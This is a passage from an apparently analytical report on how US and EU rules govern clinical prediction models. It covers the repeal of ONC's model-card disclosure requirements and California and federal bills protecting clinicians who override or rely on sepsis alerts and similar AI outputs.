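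ONC published its disclosure requirements in January 2024 in its HTI-1 rule (Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability). They covered software that learns relationships from training data and uses them to produce a prediction, classification or recommendation that supports a decision. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes that this definition applied regardless of the software's risk or purpose. It could therefore cover a model that predicts missed appointments as well as one that predicts sepsis.

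The rule applied only to models that the vendor supplied as part of its certified product. ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that these included models developed by another company if the vendor offered them to its customers. By that wording, a vendor would not have had to describe a model that a hospital built and installed itself, as Duke did with its early warning score.

For each model it supplied, the vendor had to provide a set of facts called source attributes. Mondaq's *ONC Steps Into AI Regulation* counts 31 of them in nine categories, up from 14 in ONC's original proposal. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), vendors had to provide them in plain language by 31 December 2024. They included the model's output, its intended use, uses it was not suitable for, its training and test data, measures of its performance, and a schedule for updating it and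 rechecking its validity and fairness. People often called the result a "model card".

These facts cover only part of what the nurse with the sepsis flag needs to know:

| What the reviewer needs to know | What the source attributes offered |
|---|---|
| What the model predicts, and for which patients | Intended use and unsuitable uses |
| How often its flags are right at this hospital | Performance measures, but not necessarily from this hospital |
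| What data the developers used | Descriptions of the training and test data |
| Which of this patient's values the model used, and whether any were missing | Nothing about individual patients |
| Which values raised this patient's score | Nothing about individual patients |
| What to do now, and how soon | Intended use in general, but not the hospital's instructions |

The gap in the second row can be large. Epic's updated sepsis model needed very different thresholds at Michigan and Emory, so a performance figure from one hospital could badly mislead staff at the other.

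Accounts differ on who could read the source attributes. HIMSS says that vendors had to make them available to end users, either on screen or through a link. Healthcare Dive says that access was for "a limited set of identified users", while Mondaq uses that phrase for the people who could change the information. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) says that all clinical users "can have access" and tells clinicians to ask their managers and software vendors to "show me the source attributes!" Clinicians who have to ask for the information are unlikely to read it while they have a flag to review.

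The rule also required vendors to analyse the risks of their predictive models, take steps to reduce them, and have rules for governing the models. These requirements could protect patients even if no nurse opened a model card, because a vendor that looks for problems may fix some of them.

### Why ONC removed the requirements

On 29 December 2025, less than a year after the vendors' deadline, ONC proposed removing the model cards. It released the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. The text of the rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), gives 28 October as the date for publication in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, though some law-firm summaries use the release date instead. Most of the rule takes effect 60 days after publication, on 28 December 2026 according to the National Law Review.

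HTI-5 removes all the source-attribute requirements, for both prediction models and rule-based alerts, and the duty to manage the risks of prediction models. Certified software must still let users give feedback on rule-based alerts. ONC points out that removing a requirement doesn't oblige vendors to remove the function, so they can keep their model cards.

ONC's main reason for the repeal was that the information had not been shown to be clinically useful. ONC gave this reason in its proposal, along with the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. In explaining the final rule, ONC relied on reports from software developers that most clinical users did not engage with the information, the National Law Review says.

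The other reason is cost. ONC argues that developers who spend less on certification will have more time to meet providers' needs, and that cheaper certification will bring more competitors into the market. The health department estimates that the whole rule will save more than $1.5 billion, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). That estimate also covers many requirements unrelated to prediction models, so we can't tell from it whether the model cards were worth their cost.

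Hospitals may get little of the money that developers save. Legal 500 reports that ONC assumes in its analysis that developers will invest the savings in new technology instead of lowering prices.

### What hospitals and clinicians objected to

ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the proposal, most of which covered much more than AI. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to leave the decision-support requirements unchanged and to keep the privacy and security requirements. ONC conceded on privacy and security and removed only 14 of the 34 sets of requirements it had planned to drop, but it still removed the model cards.

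Hospitals and clinicians reasonably objected that without standard disclosures, they would have to vet AI products themselves. A vendor that supplies a model to 500 hospitals can describe the training data once, but without that description each hospital has to ask for it separately. Large hospitals may have data scientists who know what to ask, but a small rural hospital is less likely to have them and has less influence over the vendor.

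Commenters also warned that vendors might charge extra for the functions ONC no longer required. ONC answered that customers probably already pay for those functions, and that separate prices would at least show them what each one costs. This answer is weak for safety information, because the hospitals least able to pay for a description of a model's limits may also be the least able to discover those limits themselves.

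The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health-record software, said it was still studying the rule but was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations. It didn't mention the model cards in its statement.

ONC expects the market to preserve the functions that customers value. This is plausible for functions such as family health history, which clinicians use and would miss, but less so for model cards. Developers have little commercial reason to keep the cards up to date if they are right that hardly anyone reads them. If a vendor changes a model without updating its card, the card could be worse than none, because a hospital might rely on performance figures that no longer apply.

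### Did disclosure change any decisions?

Neither ONC nor its critics seem to have produced evidence that a source attribute changed what a reviewer did about a flag. ONC cited the lack of demonstrated benefit, while the hospitals' main objection was about who would have to vet the models. None of the trials in earlier sections compared clinicians with and without access to a model card.

Developers reported low use of model cards, which suggests that the cards had little effect at the bedside. But these companies had to pay for the disclosures, and their reports covered a short period. The information could also be behind a link that clinicians didn't know about, so low use doesn't show that they would ignore a short warning next to the flag.

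Earlier studies offer indirect evidence for both sides. The TREWS clinicians had little time to study even the measurements on the sepsis alert page, so they would probably not have read 31 attributes. Yet some of them wanted to know whether the developers had tested the system on patients like their own, which is the kind of information a model card could provide.

The trial that added an accuracy figure and traffic lights to ChatGPT's advice comes closest to a test of disclosure. The accuracy figure resembles a source attribute because it was the same for every case. The traffic light seems more likely to have caused the improvement, because it varied with each recommendation and so could help physicians tell good advice from bad.

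The better argument for model cards is that they could help the people who choose and adjust models. If a hospital committee had known that Epic's first sepsis model relied on billing codes and antibiotic orders, it might have asked for a local test before switching on the alerts, or at least doubted the advertised accuracy. A good model card might have given the committee this information, because the source attributes included training data, test data and performance.

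This example shows how disclosure could help, but it doesn't show that disclosure did help. It also reveals a weakness in ONC's reasoning. If the main readers of model cards are the few people in each hospital who decide which models to use, then whether most clinicians read the cards is a poor measure of their value. So although ONC's doubts are a good reason to stop expecting nurses to read the cards, they are a weaker argument for no longer requiring vendors to write them.

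Researchers could test both uses. To test the effect on reviewers, a hospital could randomly assign wards to show either the usual sepsis flag or the same flag with two extra lines. One line might give the share of recent flags at that hospital that were correct, and the other might warn of old or missing values in the patient's data. Researchers would count both the correct flags staff acted on and the wrong ones they dismissed, because a low accuracy figure might lead staff to dismiss more flags of both kinds.

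Researchers could test the effect on purchasing by describing several models to hospital committees, giving only some committees the source attributes, and checking whether those committees rejected poorly performing models more often. They could also ask hospitals whether a model card had ever led them to reject a model, change a threshold or exclude a group of patients. A few well-documented cases would be more useful than a count of the clinicians who opened the card.

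### What still applies

After the repeal, hospitals will have to rely mainly on contracts for this information. Legal 500 advises them to review their software licences, because many functions that certification used to guarantee will depend on what the vendor has agreed to provide. A sensible contract for a prediction model would require the vendor to disclose the model's inputs, the patients it was tested on and its known failures, and to give notice before changing it. The hospital also needs access to past scores to measure the model's performance on its own patients.

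The health department's nondiscrimination rules also still apply to tools that support decisions about patient care. ONC had told clinicians that the source attributes could help them comply with these rules. Hospitals must still comply, but they may lose a convenient source of information for doing so.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also regulates some decision-support software. In 2016 Congress exempted certain programs for health professionals from regulation as medical devices. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. This condition applies only to software whose maker claims the exemption, so it doesn't create a general right to an explanation.

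In its 2022 guidance on the exemption, the FDA recommended giving users a plain-language account of the software's purpose, data and testing. It also recommended showing them relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected values, which the source attributes didn't cover. The FDA warned about automation bias, particularly in urgent situations where clinicians have too little time to consider other information. It revised the guidance in January 2026. The independent-review condition is in the statute, so new guidance can't repeal it, although the agency can choose not to enforce it in some cases.

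California's SB 503 documentation requirements take effect on 1 January 2027, four days after the federal requirements end. Documents kept by a developer or a hospital's legal department won't help a nurse judge a flag unless someone picks out the few facts that matter and puts them where she can see them.

Legal 500 reports that ONC might also reconsider parts of its oversight of AI in its next proposal, HTI-6, which could appear before the end of 2026. It isn't clear whether ONC will propose new disclosure requirements.

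## The right to overrule a model: California's bills and other laws

A nurse can know enough to judge a sepsis alert and still not be free to dismiss it. In 2023 Lisa Bannon reported in the Wall Street Journal that Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, got a sepsis alert she was sure was wrong. Her patient had leukaemia, which can distort the blood counts that such alerts use. Beebe said she needed a doctor's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. She followed the protocol and drew the patient's blood.

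Lawmakers in California, the US Congress and the European Union have written rules for situations like this. The rules differ most on whether an employer can punish the nurse and on who is responsible for the harm if she or the model is wrong.

### Nurses' complaints and nH Predict

Bannon also reported a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by National Nurses United, a US nurses' union. Twenty-four percent said an algorithm had prompted them to make choices they thought were not in their patients' interest. Among them, 17% said they could override it, 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% said they couldn't override it at all. These are nurses' own accounts, collected by a union that campaigns for limits on AI, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

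Hospitals describe the situation differently. A coalition of hospitals, doctors and insurers opposed one of the California bills in a letter, California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), writing that health care professionals "retain full oversight and responsibility". Both accounts could be accurate. A hospital's policy may leave the decision to "the clinician", meaning the doctor, while the nurse who gets the alert has to follow a protocol. Hospitals had protocols that nurses couldn't depart from on their own long before they had prediction models. Now a model can trigger the protocol, and a nurse may find it harder to dispute a score than a colleague's judgment.

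The best-known complaint about pressure to follow a model concerns nH Predict, which is used in health insurance to estimate how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, bought the contractor that owns the model, naviHealth, in 2020. Casey Ross and Bob Herman reported in STAT in 2023, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees, that managers had told case managers to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%.

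For a predicted stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left almost no room for judgement. If it applied to the average across a caseload, a case manager could let one patient stay longer only by ending another's stay early.

The families of two deceased UnitedHealth members sued the company in November 2023. They alleged that it used nH Predict to override doctors' judgement, and that it disciplined or dismissed staff who strayed from the predictions. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It says nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that the company's coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan.

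The families also alleged that the model has an error rate of 90%, the share of appealed denials that were reversed. This is weak evidence about the model, because very few patients appeal and those who do probably have stronger cases. A Senate subcommittee reported firmer numbers in 2024. UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, though that doesn't prove that nH Predict caused the increase.

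In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims but let the families pursue those for breach of contract and bad faith. The families argue that UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that clinical staff and doctors would make decisions. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

### AB 1979: keeping the ability to judge

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 1979 and vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September 2026. The California Nurses Association sponsored both bills, which concerned clinicians' judgement.

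AB 1979 takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care. They may not use AI to perform a clinical function that legally requires a licence, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing one.

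Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a duty to ensure that the provider "exercises" independent judgement. The law requires only that the provider be able to exercise it. A doctor who approves every recommendation unread still has that ability, so the hospital may have complied.

An earlier version of the bill, from April, was stricter and required hospitals to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a system's output and that a professional actually exercised judgement when approving one, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). The legislature later required only that hospitals take reasonable steps to ensure this. The California Hospital Association opposed the bill in March unless the author amended it, but ended up neutral, according to its *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026).

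AB 1979 covers AI systems that produce a prediction, classification or recommendation to aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. It excludes appointment booking and reminders, as long as the task doesn't require a professional licence, so it doesn't cover a clerk whose software suggests double-booking a patient. It may also exclude simple scores. California defines AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate an output, and a hospital could argue that adding up points for vital signs involves no inference. The nurses in Brisbane who complained about fixed responses were using a score of this kind.

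AB 1979 doesn't mention retaliation and gives a nurse no new way to complain. Violations by physicians go to the state's medical boards, and licensing boards can seek a court order when a violation amounts to practising without a licence. Neither process fits a case where a hospital disciplines a nurse for dismissing an alert. She could argue that a hospital hasn't taken reasonable steps if it punishes overrides, but she would need a regulator willing to act on it.

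Another new law, SB 947, may help her a little. From July 2027, it will bar employers from disciplining or dismissing workers based on software output alone. If a hospital used a program to score nurses on how often they followed alerts, a manager would need other evidence before acting on a low score. But the law wouldn't stop a manager from disciplining a nurse over a single override after personally looking into it.

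### AB 2575: punishment and blame

AB 2575 dealt with what happens after a disagreement. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), had two main parts.

**Retaliation.** The bill would have barred employers from punishing workers who provide direct patient care "based solely on" their overriding a system's output or relying on it. Workers could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner. They would still have had to meet the standard of care and follow their employer's written procedures, except any procedure that required them to accept the output or not to override it.

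That exception would have helped someone in Beebe's position, though a hospital might have been able to get around it by changing its rule. Requiring nurses to draw blood whenever the model raises an alert makes them defer to the model. If the hospital had instead required a blood draw from every patient with a fever and a fast heartbeat, that would have been an ordinary protocol, which a nurse would still have had to follow.

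If a patient sued the developer of a system or the hospital that deployed it, the defendant could not have argued that a health worker's failure to override the output was a superseding cause. A superseding cause is a later event that relieves the defendant of liability by breaking the link between the defendant's mistake and the injury. This restriction would not have applied to malpractice suits against individual licensed clinicians.

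AB 2575 would have stopped a developer from escaping liability by proving that a nurse's failure to override a wrong alert was a superseding cause of the injury. If a jury would otherwise hold the developer 50% responsible, the hospital 30% and the nurse 20%, that defense would reduce the developer's share to nothing. But the bill expressly allowed evidence of comparative fault, so the developer could still have argued that the nurse deserved 60% of the blame instead of 20%. National Nurses United therefore overstated the bill's effect when it claimed, in *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, that companies would not be able to "scapegoat" a health worker.

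California already bars a defendant from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. After the veto, a developer there can still try to put all the blame on the nurse. That argument may fail, because courts usually treat a later mistake as a superseding cause only if it was highly unusual. Experiments have repeatedly found that clinicians follow wrong predictions, so a developer would struggle to claim that nobody could have expected the nurse to do so.

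### The arguments over AB 2575 and the veto

The bill's author, Liz Ortega, argued that employers press health workers to defer to systems that may be opaque or wrong, and that workers risk being blamed when a recommendation fails. In a National Nurses United press release, a union nurse said that workplaces introduce new AI "most of the time without our knowledge".

The hospitals' coalition, which included the California Medical Association, objected that workers would have "unrestrained authority" to override a system without review. A hospital that disciplined a nurse for a dangerous override, or even examined the case in peer review, might be breaking the law.

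This objection is too strong for the text that reached the governor. The Labor Commissioner could have considered other reasons for the punishment, such as a failure to meet the standard of care, so a hospital could still have acted against a nurse who dismissed an alert without looking at the patient. The coalition wrote its letter on 18 August, before the last three rounds of amendments, which also removed the disclosure duties it had called unworkable. SB 503, covered in the previous section, imposes some disclosure duties of its own. The coalition's worry still has some basis, because a hospital that expects a complaint after every disciplinary case may stop examining bad overrides, and patients would be worse off.

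Holland & Knight reports that Newsom vetoed the bill because he considered its "solely based on" standard impractical and thought the Labor Commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. He praised the bill's aims and urged the legislature to return to the subject.

The first reason has some merit. Employers rarely punish anyone for a single stated reason, so a hospital could usually have cited a second, such as poor record-keeping. The warning that NarxCare should never be the "sole justification" for refusing a drug has the same weakness. But adding the word "solely" to the original bill weakened its protection and later gave the governor a reason to reject the bill. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), an analysis from April, lists the addition among the changes that the bill's author accepted to address opponents' concerns.

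To answer the second objection, the bill stated that the Commissioner did not have to decide whether a worker had met the standard of care. In practice, that decision would have been hard to avoid. If a nurse says the hospital dismissed her for overriding an alert, and the hospital says it dismissed her for overriding it carelessly, someone has to decide whether she was careless. A new bill could give that question to a panel of nurses and doctors.

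### The federal Right to Override Act

Two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal, introduced a stronger version, the *Right to Override Act* (2025), or S. 2997, in the U.S. Senate on 9 October 2025. It went to the health committee the same day. It isn't law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

Employers would have to adopt a policy that lets professionals override an output "in a timely manner" when they judge that appropriate for the patient. They would also have to train staff in when and how to override, and set up a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers to review the systems every quarter. A rule that a nurse must first find a doctor to approve her override would probably be hard to reconcile with the required override policy.

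An employer could not take adverse action against a professional "because" of an override that complied with the policy. Adverse action includes dismissal, a worse schedule or a bad performance review. "Because" is easier to prove than "based solely on", since an employer couldn't avoid liability just by naming a second reason. The Labor Department could impose penalties of up to $76,987 per violation, and professionals could sue.

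The bill also covers professionals who make coverage decisions for health plans, so licensed case managers like those at naviHealth would have a right to depart from a predicted length of stay. Neither California bill would have helped them, because AB 2575 protected only workers who provide direct patient care and AB 1979 applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices. Several states have separate laws against insurers using AI to make clinical decisions without a clinician, according to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026). An insurer might satisfy such a law with a case manager who must stay within 1% of the prediction and so has no real choice.

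The federal bill would bar employers from sharing records of how often a particular professional follows or rejects a system's outputs, except in a few situations such as lawsuits. This would make it harder to rank nurses by how often they follow the system. But the same records could also help hospitals give nurses feedback on the alerts they dismissed. The bill allows hospitals to review how the systems perform, but doesn't make clear whether a supervisor could go through a nurse's own overrides with her.

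| | AB 1979 (law) | AB 2575 (vetoed) | S. 2997 (not passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Reasonable steps to preserve the ability to judge | No retaliation based solely on an override or on reliance | A policy that allows timely overrides, with training and a committee |
| Job protection for overriding | None stated | Yes | Yes |
| Job protection for obeying | None stated | Yes | None stated |
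| Lawsuits over harm to patients | No new rule | Failure to override can't be a superseding cause | Overriding gives no protection from malpractice claims |
| Scheduling tools | Exempt | Exempt | No stated exemption |
| Enforcement | Mainly licensing boards | Labor Commissioner | Two federal departments, state attorneys general and private lawsuits |

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation, and to stop the system.

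The article names automation bias and requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware that they may tend to rely too much on the output, particularly when the system gives recommendations for a person to decide on. Naming the bias is unusually direct for a law, but awareness is a modest goal. Flawed advice misled even the physicians in Pakistan who had trained in evaluating AI output.

Article 26 requires organisations that use the system, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The authority requirement comes closer to addressing Beebe's complaint than anything in AB 1979, because a nurse who needs permission to disregard an alert lacks the authority to oversee it. But a hospital could respond by making the doctor the official overseer, and the nurse would still need permission.

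These duties were due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems the Act lists by use, such as those that sort emergency patients by urgency. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. A sepsis model sold to help diagnose patients would normally have the later date.

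National law and a new EU directive on defective products, rather than the AI Act, determine who pays when a patient is harmed. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. Under it, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person isn't reduced when someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. This goes further than AB 2575, which would have let a developer argue for a smaller share of the liability.

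### One sepsis alert under four texts

In a hypothetical case, a nurse gets a sepsis alert for a patient on her ward. She examines him, finds no sign of infection, and dismisses the alert. He does have sepsis, and six hours later he is in intensive care.

None of the four texts makes her liable merely because the alert was right. In a negligence case, the court would ask whether she acted as a reasonably careful nurse would have in the same circumstances. The Medical Board of California describes the standard for physicians in much the same way. If four in five alerts on her ward are false, dismissing this one after a proper examination may be reasonable even though it was right. Dismissing it without an examination would be much harder to defend. If she was negligent, the hospital would usually have to pay, since employers are generally liable for mistakes that staff make at work.

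Now suppose the alert is wrong and the nurse obeys it, starting intravenous fluids as the hospital's protocol requires. The patient has heart failure, the fluid collects in his lungs, and he ends up in intensive care too. A court would ask the same question about her conduct. Having followed the alert is a poor defense if a careful nurse would have noticed the heart failure, but the protocol weakens the hospital's defense, and the developer may also be sued over the wrong alert.

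| Text | She dismisses a correct alert | She obeys a wrong alert |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1979 | Negligence law applies as before. The hospital may discipline her, unless a regulator decides that this took away her ability to judge. | Negligence law applies as before. The protocol may itself break the law if she couldn't refuse. The hospital or developer can try to argue that her failure to override ended its liability. |
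| AB 2575, if it had passed | The hospital could not punish her for the override alone, but could for a careless examination. | The hospital could not punish her for the reliance alone. It and the developer could argue only for a smaller share of the blame. |
| S. 2997, if it passes | The hospital can't punish her for an override that complied with its policy. The patient can still sue. | It gives her no job protection. State law decides who pays. |
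| EU AI Act, once the duties apply | National law decides her liability. She should have had the authority to dismiss the alert. | National law decides her liability. Regulators can ask whether the developer and hospital prepared her for automation bias. The developer may owe the patient full compensation if the software was defective. |

The two mistakes did similar harm, but dismissing an alert probably feels riskier to the nurse than obeying one. If she dismisses it, the record shows that she disagreed with a sepsis warning, whereas if she obeys, she has followed the protocol like everyone else on the ward and shares any blame with the people who wrote it. A nurse who wants to protect herself will obey, even when she thinks it's worse for the patient.

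The federal bill would correct some of this imbalance, because protecting the jobs of people who override a model makes disagreeing less risky. But a nurse also needs some protection when she relies on a system her employer told her to use. Otherwise a hospital could install a poor model, tell staff to use their judgement, and discipline whoever fails to catch its mistakes. Of the four texts, only AB 2575 protected her job both when she overrode the system and when she relied on it.

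### A right to override without time to check

All of these rules assume that the reviewer looks at the case. In 2023, Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong reported for ProPublica and The Capitol Forum on a review system at Cigna, another large US insurer. Software picked out claims for tests or treatments that weren't on an approved list for the patient's diagnosis, and company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took ten seconds. Cigna replied that the system used simple sorting technology to speed up payment for routine tests, and that it didn't deny anyone care because the patients had already had the treatment.

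The software matched codes and did not make predictions, but the same thing could happen with any list of flags. The Cigna doctors were licensed and, as far as the reporting shows, could have refused to sign any of the denials. If a hospital had its doctors approve a model's recommendations this way, it could claim under AB 1979 that they had kept the ability to use their judgement. The April version of the bill would have been harder to satisfy because it required doctors to use their judgement.

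The hospital in the earlier invented example gets 1,200 sepsis flags, of which 240 are right. If a proper check takes five minutes, checking them all takes 100 hours. If the staff have 25 hours to spare, they can give each flag 75 seconds, or check 300 properly and leave 900 unchecked. If they choose the 300 at random, they will find only about 60 of the 240 patients with sepsis. The right to override means little for the other 900 flags, because nobody has checked those patients and so nobody has a basis for disagreeing.

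A hospital could also discourage nurses from overriding alerts without writing a rule against it. If a nurse can accept an alert with one click but has to telephone a doctor and write an explanation to dismiss it, she will accept more alerts on a busy night. Asking for a short reason for a dismissal is still sensible, but accepting an alert that leads to a risky treatment should take as much thought as dismissing it.

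A regulator deciding whether a hospital had taken "reasonable steps" under AB 1979 could ask how many flags each reviewer gets per shift, how long they spend on each, how many steps an override takes, and whether the hospital has ever disciplined anyone for overriding a flag. A doctor who is already treating a patient for sepsis can rightly dismiss the alert in two seconds, but nobody can review 50 different patients in ten seconds. The federal bill requires training and timely overrides but sets no limit on workload. Regulators could read the EU's requirement of "necessary support" to include enough time for reviews. A hospital that can't find the staff to check its flags could raise the threshold for a flag, but it would then miss more patients.
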